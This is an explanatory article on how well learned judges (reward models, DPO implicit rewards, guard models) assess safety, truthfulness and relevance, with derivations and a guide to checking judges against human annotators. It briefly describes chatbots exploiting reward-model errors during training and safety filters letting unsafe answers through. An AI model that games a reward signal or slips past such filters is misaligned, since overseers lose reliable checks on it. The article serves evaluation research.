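# How reliably fine-tuned models judge safety, truthfulness and relevance, and how to check them against human annotators

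## What a learned judge is, and what it would take to trust one

A learned judge is a model that scores, ranks or classifies answers in place of a person. Both the judge and the system that wrote the answers are usually large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. A language model writes text piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. Learned judges are attractive because they are fast. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gathered about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in five weeks, far more than a panel of human readers could manage. Speed doesn't make those verdicts trustworthy, because an answer can be unsafe, untrue or irrelevant, and a judge may catch one of these failures and miss another.

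### Preference pairs and scores

Developers make many learned judges by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model already trained on a huge body of text and training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. For judging, each example is usually a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label recording which answer is better. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most public datasets either relied on a single rater or release only the majority's choice. A narrow split among raters then looks the same in the data as a unanimous vote.

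A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give each answer a single score. Developers typically start from a language model and add a small component that converts its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. They then adjust the whole until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give in its standard form. If two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that raters prefer the first is

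$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, so the probability that raters prefer the first is 7.39 / 10.11, or roughly 73%. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the raters' choice. In this example it is 0.31 if they chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, and a single score can't be interpreted without another to compare it with.

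A chatbot can also act as a judge without having any scoring component. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common tuning method, trains the chatbot on preference pairs directly and skips the separate reward model. Anyone who has both the tuned model and its untuned version can then compute an implicit reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y \mid x)}$$

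Here $\pi$ is the probability a model assigns to the whole answer and $\beta$ is a fixed positive constant. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this kind of judge and an ordinary reward model can share the same starting model, data and training penalty. They differ only in how they compute the score.

Suppose the untuned model gives a good answer a probability of one in a million and a bad answer four in a million, and tuning moves these to two and three in a million. With $\beta$ set to 1, the implicit reward is ln 2, about 0.69, for the good answer and ln 0.75, about −0.29, for the bad one. The good answer has the higher implicit reward, but the tuned model is still more likely to write the bad one. Because implicit reward and probability can rank answers differently, Chen and colleagues separate the accuracy of the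 implicit reward from ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

### Judges that write their verdicts

Other judges write a verdict as text. The simplest is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model with instructions to judge and no training for that task. One template, printed in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), contains a conversation, one criterion (for instance, that the answer mentions the stomach trouble iron tablets can cause) and an instruction to give an explanation followed by true or false. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of language models against professional codes of ethics, defines a judge as the combination of the model, the prompt template and the list of fields it receives. Its developers froze all of these before collecting human labels, so that nobody could adjust the judge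 to suit the labels. By that definition, rewording the prompt creates a new judge, and a check of the old one may not apply to it.

A fine-tuned judge is a model trained on examples of verdicts. JudgeLM, one of the datasets for this purpose, has a training set of 99,647 answer pairs, according to *VERA* (2026). In the dominant training method, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the model reads a prompt and two answers, writes its reasoning, and then gives a verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason still receives a 1. The training seems to help. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared six fine-tuned judges with the models they started from and found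 most of them more robust.

Guard models have the narrower job of labelling text as safe or unsafe. The team behind the Qwen language models fine-tuned a recent example, Qwen3Guard, on more than 1.19 million samples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes three labels: safe, unsafe, and "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. People labelled some of the data, and several Qwen models voted on the rest, with a small hand-labelled set as reference. The boundary between safe and unsafe depends partly on the mixture of training examples the developers chose. When they doubled the proportion of safe examples, the model began to pass borderline cases that it had previously flagged.

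Any of these judges can also score its own answers or those of the model it is built on. This is cheap, but it raises concerns about self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers by others.

Developers use learned judges for evaluation, filtering and training. In evaluation, the judge's verdicts decide which of two systems looks better. Norman and colleagues point to hundreds of documented deployments in industry. As a filter, a judge picks which examples enter a training set, selects the best of several drafts, or blocks an answer before a user sees it. In training, the chatbot learns to raise the judge's score. A flaw in the judge can do the most damage here, because training searches for whatever scores well. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats both benchmark scores and reward signals as proxies that can improve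 while the quality they represent stays uncertain.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a parent writes, "My six-year-old has a temperature of 38.5C and feels miserable. What can I give to bring it down?" Here, an answer is truthful if its statements are correct, relevant if it addresses what the parent asked, and safe if acting on it is unlikely to hurt the child.

| Candidate answer | Safe | True | Relevant |
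|---|---|---|---|
| Give paracetamol as the leaflet directs, with plenty to drink, and get medical advice if it does not help. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No medicine can lower a fever. Offer plenty to drink and ask a doctor if you are worried. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A digital thermometer goes in the armpit, and normal temperature varies slightly between children. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aspirin brings down a high temperature. | No | Yes | Yes |

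The paracetamol and thermometer answers both follow *High temperature (fever) in children*, an advice page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The aspirin answer is relevant, and it is true, since NHS 111 Wales' *Aspirin* lists bringing down a high temperature among the drug's uses. But the NHS's *Who can take low-dose aspirin* tells parents never to give aspirin to a child under 16 unless a doctor prescribes it, because of a possible link with Reye's syndrome, a very rare condition that can seriously damage the liver and brain. The clinical review *Aspirin use in children for fever or viral syndromes* (2000) reports an association between aspirin and the syndrome but no proof that aspirin causes it. A judge of truthfulness should therefore mark down an answer that calls the link proven, even though its practical advice would be sound.

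The aspirin answer would be ordinary advice for most adults, so a judge needs to consider the child's age, given in the question, to assess whether it is safe. The meaning of "safety" also differs between instruments. Malik and colleagues score factuality, safety and focus (roughly, relevance) separately, but their safety questions mostly concern whether a harmful request should be refused. Qwen3Guard's policy lists categories such as violence, illegal acts and self-harm, but not careless medical advice, so the aspirin answer might well pass. A high safety score on either instrument would therefore be of little use to a parent asking about aspirin.

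If a rater compares the paracetamol answer with each of the others, it wins on truth against the claim that no medicine works, on relevance against the thermometer answer, and on safety against the aspirin answer. In each case the dataset records only that the paracetamol answer was better. If most of the pairs in a training set resemble the thermometer case, a reward model can do well by learning to favour answers that stay on the subject, and it may then score the aspirin answer highly. Comparing the aspirin answer with the false but harmless one is harder because the rater has to weigh truth against safety, and the label shows only which answer the rater preferred.

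In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the information such labels leave out. They asked 21 judges to choose the better answer overall in 50,013 pairs and, separately, to compare the answers on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case about a home workout, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on the better answer, although all 19 found the same answer more specific and all 18 with a consistent view on insight found the other more insightful. They differed over which attributes mattered more. Reweighting the attributes, without changing the judges themselves, raised average agreement with reference labels from 66.48% to 71.97%.

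The 85.9% average leaves out many of the shakier comparisons, because Cao and colleagues excluded two judges with severe position bias and counted an attribute comparison only where each judge made a definite choice that stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Agreement also varied widely by attribute. Among judges that chose different winners, it was 91.5% on harmfulness but 64.2% on factual accuracy, where chance alone would give about 50%. A good part of the disagreement about truth therefore seems to lie in how the judges read the facts, and reweighting the attributes will not resolve that part.

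### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

A model that writes good answers isn't necessarily a good judge, and Razin and colleagues showed that a model can judge well without being able to produce correct answers itself. They used an artificial task, finding Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained a small language model on pairs of valid and invalid routes and used its implicit reward as the judge. It ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, but the same model generated no correct routes when asked to produce its own.

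Ranking answers is also different from judging each one on its own. A judge comparing the aspirin answer with the thermometer answer has to pick a winner even though neither helps the parent. A filter has to decide whether an answer is good enough to show. The Bradley-Terry formula supplies no natural cut-off for that decision, because adding the same amount to every score changes none of its predictions, so somebody has to set the threshold using answers of known quality. *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, from No More Marking, an organisation that assesses school essays, reports that both people and AI prefer comparing pieces of work to placing each one in a category. A judge may do well at comparing answers, which is the easier task, and still do badly at deciding whether an answer is good enough to show.

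Trusting a judge also requires a way to identify which of its verdicts are wrong. *VERA* treats estimating a verdict's reliability as a separate task from judging. A judge that errs on one answer in ten is far more useful if it can pass its doubtful cases to a person. Its confidence should be calibrated, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. The 73% in the worked example above is a forecast of what raters would choose, not confidence in this sense. If raters tend to miss the danger of aspirin, an accurate forecast will reflect the same error.

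### The same verdict and the right verdict

People who design school examinations distinguish reliability, getting the same result each time, from validity, measuring what they meant to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, give the extreme case of an AI marker that measured only essay length. Its marks would be highly reproducible but useless for judging the writing. Norman and colleagues make the same point with a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first, and so gives the same verdicts whenever the test is repeated.

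Some real judges show milder versions of this. Two of the models that Norman's team tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, yet both favoured one position. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was off by 0.192, choosing one position about 69% of the time. A developer who checked only for repeatability would have missed this bias.

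Removing such biases does not make a judge valid either. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that never reacts to irrelevant changes may also fail to react to relevant ones. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, using small edits that human annotators had sorted by whether they should change the verdict. Rewording a claim in a more formal style should not change it, but turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins should. With the judges set to comparable steadiness, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The experiment covers only overclaiming, and its figures may not hold for safety or relevance, but the same kind of test is easy to apply to them. For example, replacing "paracetamol"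 with "aspirin" changes one word of the answer to the parent, and a valid judge of safety must react to it.

Validity also depends on what a judge is used for. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guidelines for people who use these judges, adopts a social science definition, under which a measurement is valid when its scores can be meaningfully interpreted in relation to a stated concept. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) likewise argues that researchers must assess judges in the context where they will be used. For example, a guard model may be valid for detecting bomb-making instructions but not for detecting bad advice about children's medicines.

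Establishing validity requires a reference outside the judge, usually human annotators. In Christodoulou and Wheadon's assessments of creative writing, two people agree on the better essay about 85% of the time, and the AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. They interpret this as evidence that people and the AI judges value the same things in children's writing. The evidence is decent, but the raw percentage includes matches that would occur by chance, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, and separate error rates for good and bad answers. If the human markers favored long essays, an AI judge with the same bias would also agree with them more often.

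## Theory: whether training on preferences teaches a model to rank answers

Comparing a judge with human annotators shows how often it errs. A more basic, theoretical question is whether training on preference pairs would teach a model to rank better answers above worse ones even if the labels were sound and the training went perfectly. Even then, a chatbot often wouldn't assign higher probabilities to the better answers. There is more reason to expect implicit rewards and the scores of ordinary reward models to rank answers correctly, but no score shows the point at which an answer becomes safe, and a single score can't measure safety, truthfulness and relevance separately.

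### The DPO loss

The older way to tune a chatbot on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model on preference pairs, then train the chatbot to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty weighted by a constant $\beta$. The penalty grows as the chatbot's probabilities drift from those of its untuned version. It also limits over-optimisation, in which the chatbot exploits errors in the reward model.

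Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the first stage. For any reward $r$, the chatbot that best balances reward against drift has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But solving the equation for the reward gives

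$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we take the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only that difference. Putting the implicit reward into the usual training penalty gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

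$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference into a probability. The tuned model starts out identical to the untuned one, so both implicit rewards are initially zero and the loss on every pair is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls when training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, even if the preferred answer remains less likely.

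### What perfect training would achieve

In their 2024 paper on preference rankings, Chen and colleagues worked out where this process ends. Let $a$ be the share of raters who prefer the first answer. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and training is perfect, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

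Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between the two rewards is $\ln(a/(1-a))$. Substituting that gap into the formula for the best chatbot proves the result, which holds for both RLHF and DPO.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer the first answer to the second and $\beta$ is 0.1. Perfect training would then multiply the odds of the first answer over the second by 7/3 to the tenth power, which is about 4,800 (a natural logarithm of 8.5). This would reverse the order if the untuned model made the second answer 1,000 times as probable as the first, but if it made it 10,000 times as probable, the second answer would still be about twice as probable after training.

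The probabilities of two whole answers commonly differ by a factor of 10,000. A language model computes the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces, so ten extra pieces at 40% each divide the total by about 9,500. A better answer that is one short sentence longer could therefore still rank below a worse one after training. One of the hardest pairs that Chen and colleagues list follows a conversation about choosing a VPN, a service that encrypts an internet connection. The preferred answer is a long paragraph of advice and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Under Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, the short reply's log-probability was 457.6 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, perfect training would reverse that order only if more than $7 \times 10^{19}$ raters chose the advice for every one who chose the short reply.

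A smaller $\beta$ makes reversals easier because the exponent is $1/\beta$, but it may also let the chatbot drift further from the original language model.

### Why the loss can fall while the ranking stays wrong

Chen and colleagues also proved how low the loss must go before a misranked pair comes right. If the untuned model favours the rejected answer by $c$ in log-probability, the tuned model ranks the pair correctly exactly when

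$$L \le -\ln \sigma(\beta c)$$

In the earlier example, tuning raised the probability of a good answer from one to two in a million and lowered that of a bad one from four to three in a million. With $\beta$ at 1, this more than halves the loss, from 0.69 to 0.32, but the bad answer remains more likely until the loss falls to 0.22.

The loss required to correct a pair's ranking drops quickly as the initial error grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an initial gap of 20 requires a loss of 0.13, and a gap of 50 requires 0.007. Training also puts less weight on such pairs too early. The DPO update applies $\sigma$ to the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the preferred answer's, and weights the pair by the result. That weight starts at one half and, for a pair with an initial gap of 50, falls to 0.007 by the time the two answers are equally probable.

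*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem geometrically. It shows that, as $\beta$ grows, the DPO loss divided by $\beta$ approaches a rule that penalises the tuned model only if it favours the preferred answer by less than the untuned model did. If the untuned model favoured the rejected answer by 20, a tuned model that still favours it by 15 incurs no penalty under this rule. The paper calls the set of models that improve on the untuned model but still favour the rejected answer an "undesirable solution space".

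Yang and colleagues' condition for avoiding a wrong final ranking follows from Chen's formula, written in terms of rewards instead of rater shares. But they also conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever the condition fails. This is harder to accept, because Chen proves that both methods have the same optimum, whichever answer it favours. If perfect DPO leaves a pair in the wrong order, perfect RLHF with the same $\beta$ does too.

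To address this, Yang's team add a margin to the loss, so that training has to raise the preferred answer's probability further relative to the rejected one's. Llama 3 8B tuned this way won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, compared with 28.9% for ordinary DPO. The gain is modest, and because a win rate measures what a chatbot writes, we can't tell from it how many preference pairs changed order.

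### The measurements from 2024

To see how far real models fell short, Chen and colleagues took pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human votes on each pair. They used the votes to estimate $a$, and from it the ranking accuracy that perfect training would reach. They didn't know $\beta$ for every model, so they tried values from 0.01 to 10. The ideal figures below are medians over those values.

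| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Length-adjusted accuracy | Length-adjusted ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Length explains part of the gap. Raters usually choose the longer answer, and longer answers have lower probabilities, so a model can score below 50% without preferring bad content. The adjusted columns correct for this by averaging the probabilities over the pieces of each answer. Chatbots don't write from those averages, though, and Chen's team note that there is no clear way to make them do so. The unadjusted figures are therefore closer to a chatbot's behaviour. The adjusted figures are a fairer test of whether it can tell the answers apart, but even they are barely better than chance.

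The ideal figures are probably too high, because the researchers treated a preference as almost certain, with about one dissenter in a thousand, when all four raters agreed. But if 85% of all raters preferred an answer, four randomly chosen raters would still agree on it about half the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a near-certain preference can overcome an initial gap of 69, while an 85% majority can overcome a gap of only 17.

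Comparing models before and after tuning avoids this difficulty. On the same dataset, DPO training had almost no effect on which answer was more probable. Tulu 2 7B went from 41.9% to 42.1%, and Zephyr 7B from 41.5% to 42.1%. The length-adjusted figures changed just as little.

The researchers also tracked how rankings changed while they trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a large set of human preferences about chatbot answers. When the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model had initially ranked in the wrong order. Ranking accuracy on the training pairs improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. They got the same main result with GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B.

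The percentages describe only these small models, which date from 2024 or earlier. The formula applies more widely, but not to methods that drop the untuned model from the loss. *SimPO* (2024) proposes one such method to remove the mismatch between the reward DPO trains and the probabilities a chatbot uses to generate text.

Higher ranking accuracy isn't always desirable either. As Chen's team trained Pythia further from its starting point, its ranking accuracy kept rising while its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, began to fall. The team doesn't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

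### Judging by implicit reward instead

Someone using a DPO-tuned chatbot as a judge would normally compare implicit rewards, not probabilities. As Chen and colleagues point out, the low figures above are weak evidence of how well this works. The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly once the loss on that pair drops below 0.69.

*RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, shows how large the difference can be. Tulu 2 DPO 7B scored 71.7 there by implicit reward, compared with its 42% ranking accuracy on AlpacaFarm. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different pairs. The 71.7 is also an average that includes 97.5 on ordinary chat but only 47.7 on a group of older preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. Several ordinary reward models scored above 70 on that group, although some had trained on data from the same sources.

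The implicit reward can also misrank pairs used for training. On the VPN pair, the average loss over three runs was 3.05. Since a correct order requires a loss below 0.69, the implicit reward must have ranked "You're welcome" higher in at least one run.

Two teams compared the implicit reward with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of judge from three small language models. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, and the ordinary reward model did better in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, it did better in more than 90%, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most. The ordinary reward model also produced better chatbots when Lin's team used each judge to label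 new data for two further rounds of tuning. Chatbots tuned with its labels won 13.9% of comparisons against GPT-4, while those tuned with the implicit reward's labels won 11.1%.

Razin and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in 2025. They trained both kinds of judge on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, starting from six models, and measured how often each ranked a pair correctly:

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
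|---|---|---|
| Held-out chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Their explanation for the first two rows is that the two kinds of judge learn differently. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, so training on one answer tends to raise the scores of others with a similar meaning. An implicit reward depends on the probability of each particular word. If the preferred answer in a training pair begins "Give paracetamol", training makes "paracetamol" more probable after "Give". Because the probabilities at that point must add up to one, other words become less probable, and these may include "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug. An equally good answer to an American parent could then get a lower implicit reward than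 before.

Razin's team proved an extreme version of this. If answers are one word long and the network's internal representations stay fixed, an implicit reward ranks words it hasn't seen in training no better than chance, while an ordinary reward model can still rank them correctly. Real answers don't meet these conditions, but implicit rewards did far worse than chance in an experiment with longer answers. The team trained judges to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four phrasings of each, and then tested them on paraphrases. The ordinary reward models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked about 2% correctly because training had pushed the rewards of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

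None of this explains why the implicit reward did better in the third row, a question Razin's team leave to later work. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark built around subtle errors and differences of style, also found DPO-tuned models ahead of comparable reward models. Implicit rewards are therefore not always the weaker judges, though they seem especially fragile when the wording changes but the subject stays the same.

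### What a low loss guarantees about the scores

Whichever kind of score a judge uses, a very low loss ensures a good ranking. Every misranked pair has a loss of at least 0.69, so with an average loss of 0.07, at most about one pair in ten is misranked. Judges don't reach a loss that low on real preference data. A judge that misranks a quarter of the pairs, as the better judges do on Razin's held-out chat answers, has an average loss of at least 0.17.

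*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves that, with the standard losses, a judge can be close to the lowest loss its network can reach without being close to the best ranking its network can reach. This holds for both ordinary reward models and implicit rewards. The proof uses a dataset with a single pair of answers so alike that the network can barely separate them. If the largest gap it can produce between their scores is 0.01, the lowest possible loss is 0.688. A judge that gives every answer a score of zero has a loss of 0.693, almost as good, but it doesn't put the better answer first. As the answers become more alike, the difference in loss shrinks towards zero while the judge's ranking error stays at 100%.

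This is a worst case, and it depends on counting a tie as an error. We can't infer from it how often near-identical pairs cause errors in real datasets, where many pairs differ plainly. Near-identical pairs still matter for safety. "Give paracetamol" and "Give aspirin" are nearly the same sentence, and a network that represents both as advice to take a common painkiller will score them alike. Confusing them would add very little to the average loss.

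Mohri and Zhong show that requiring a minimum gap between the two scores restores a guarantee. They recommend a larger gap for answers that differ more in meaning, so that training doesn't force a distinction between synonyms. Answers from a model they tuned this way won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons. For safety, though, this approach would depend on how developers measure difference in meaning. If they use a measure that treats two painkillers as close, the required gap would be smallest in a case where a parent needs it to be large.

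### No score means "safe"

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be useless as a filter. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of the Bradley-Terry predictions, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the amount can even be different for every prompt. Take any reward model $r$ and add an amount $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the answer:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

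For two answers to the same prompt, $f(x)$ cancels. The two reward models therefore have the same loss on every preference pair, so we cannot use such pairs to choose between the models, however many we collect.

Suppose a reward model scores the paracetamol answer at 5 and the aspirin answer at 3. On a request for bomb-making instructions, it scores a refusal at 1 and the instructions at −1. A filter that passes everything above 2 would show the parent the aspirin answer and block the refusal. No other threshold works either, because the aspirin answer scores higher than the refusal. Subtracting 4 from both scores on the fever question leaves the loss unchanged, but a threshold of zero then sorts all four answers correctly. A developer can't determine from preference data which of these two models the training has produced.

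Because a single network scores all prompts, the added amounts won't be completely arbitrary, and a threshold may work tolerably well across similar questions. Training doesn't guarantee this, so a developer would have to confirm it on answers of known safety. Centring the scores on zero doesn't solve the problem, because an average answer isn't necessarily safe. *RewardBench* also found few reward models whose scores were centred on zero.

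An implicit reward does have a fixed zero, because it compares an answer's probability before and after tuning. The reward is zero when tuning left that probability unchanged, so a positive reward for the aspirin answer would mean only that tuning made the chatbot more likely to write it. To make zero mean "just safe enough", developers need labels on individual answers, like those they use to train guard models.

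### One label for three qualities

The remaining limit concerns what the score measures. Imagine that an answer earns one point each for being safe, true and relevant, and that a reward model multiplies these points by three weights and adds them up:

$$r = w_s S + w_t T + w_r R$$

A preference label carries information only about the difference between two such sums. If the preferred answer in every training pair is better on all three qualities, the difference is always $w_s + w_t + w_r$. Training can find that total but not the separate weights. Three reward models with a total of 3 then look identical on the training data and disagree completely about whether the aspirin answer (true and relevant but unsafe) beats the thermometer answer (safe and true but irrelevant):

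| Weights for safe, true, relevant | Predicted share preferring the better answer in training pairs | Predicted share preferring aspirin to thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 3, 0, 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 0, 0, 3 | 95% | 95% |

The last model gives no weight to safety, and its loss would be no higher for it. Real datasets are less uniform, but the same problem arises to a lesser degree whenever good qualities tend to occur together. The choice of training pairs can then change which qualities a judge rewards. Two versions of the Zephyr chatbot in *RewardBench* differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. The later version scored 95.3 on chat, up from 91.6, but 61.0 on safety, down from 74.3.

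Developers can reduce the confusion by collecting pairs that differ in one quality at a time, or by asking annotators about each quality separately. But even with the right weights, a single number loses information. If all three weights are 1, the aspirin answer and the thermometer answer both score 2, and the score doesn't show which one could hurt a child. This is a good reason to test the three qualities separately, as RewardBench 2 does.

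Pooling labels from different people causes a related problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when there are at least two types of rater, no method can reliably learn from pooled labels alone which answer has the higher average reward. For example, suppose 70% of raters have never heard of Reye's syndrome and prefer the aspirin answer to the thermometer answer by 1 point. The other 30% know the danger and prefer the thermometer answer by 3 points. The thermometer answer has the higher average reward, by 0.2 points. But the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73% of the first group and 5% of the second will choose aspirin, so 52.6% of all labels favor the aspirin answer. The percentage would be the same if every rater preferred the aspirin answer by about 0.1 points. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would rank aspirin first in both cases, and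 only a record of which rater gave which label could distinguish them.

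## How to check a judge against human annotators

Developers compare a judge's verdicts with human labels because they can't work out from theory how often a particular judge errs. A weak judge can still score well in this comparison, especially when bad answers are rare.

### Collecting the labels

A developer who wants to use a safety judge on a chatbot that answers health questions should start with a random sample of the answers it gave to real users. The judge's error rates on a public dataset may not carry over to this chatbot. The sample should be random because if it over-represents alarming answers, for example, the share of unsafe answers in it will be too high.

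The next step is to write guidelines that define "unsafe". Annotators reading the aspirin answer need to know whether to take the child's age into account, and whether an answer is unsafe if it would hurt only a few readers. The judge needs the same definition, or it may disagree with the annotators only because they were answering different questions. For example, in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) checked a judge of helpfulness by asking both the judge and the annotators which of two responses was more helpful to the user.

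Several people, ideally three or more, then label each answer independently. With only one label per answer, the developer can't tell a careless label from a hard case. The annotators shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, which might sway them and make the judge look more accurate than it is. The developer should also decide in advance how to combine the labels into one reference label, for example by majority vote. The usual error measures treat that label as correct, although annotators make mistakes and sometimes disagree for good reasons.

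Developers often use some of the labelled answers to improve the judge's prompt or choose a threshold. The judge will then tend to do better on those answers than on new ones, so its error rates should be measured on a separate test set. If the developer changes the judge after seeing the test results, the next check needs new labelled answers.

### Measures of agreement and error

In a hypothetical test, human annotators label 1,000 answers and call 100 of them unsafe. The judge flags 80 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 safe answers.

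| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People call it unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| People call it safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers that the judge and the human annotators label the same way. Here it is 935 out of 1,000, or 93.5%. If we treat the human labels as the truth, this is also the judge's accuracy. It is only 3.5 percentage points higher than the 90% a judge would score by calling every answer safe.

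Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept using the labels as often as they do now:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The annotators call 10% of answers unsafe and the judge flags 12.5%. By chance, they would both choose "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.125 = 1.25% of answers and both choose "safe" on 0.9 × 0.875 = 78.75%, so chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.8. Kappa is therefore (0.935 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.675. For the judge that calls everything safe, observed and chance agreement are both 0.9, so kappa is 0.

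Cohen's kappa compares two raters. For larger groups, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, describe as suitable for several annotators, missing labels and ordered scales such as one to five stars. For simple categories it is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the share of pairs of labels on the same answer that disagree, and $D_e$ is the share that would disagree if we drew pairs at random from all the labels. The judge and the people disagree on 6.5% of answers. Of their 2,000 labels, 225 are "unsafe", so a random pair disagrees about 20% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.065/0.20, or about 0.675, which is almost identical to kappa here. Both are 1 when agreement is perfect and around 0 when it is at chance level.

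None of these figures shows which kind of error the judge makes. For that we need three others:

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | What share of the unsafe answers does the judge flag? | 80/100 = 80% |
| Specificity | What share of the safe answers does it pass? | 855/900 = 95% |
| Precision | What share of its flags are right? | 80/125 = 64% |

A second judge that flagged 60 of the unsafe answers and 11 of the safe ones would have the same kappa, 0.675, and a higher accuracy, 94.9%. But it would let through 40 unsafe answers instead of 20, which matters far more than the small gain in accuracy if the judge filters what parents read.

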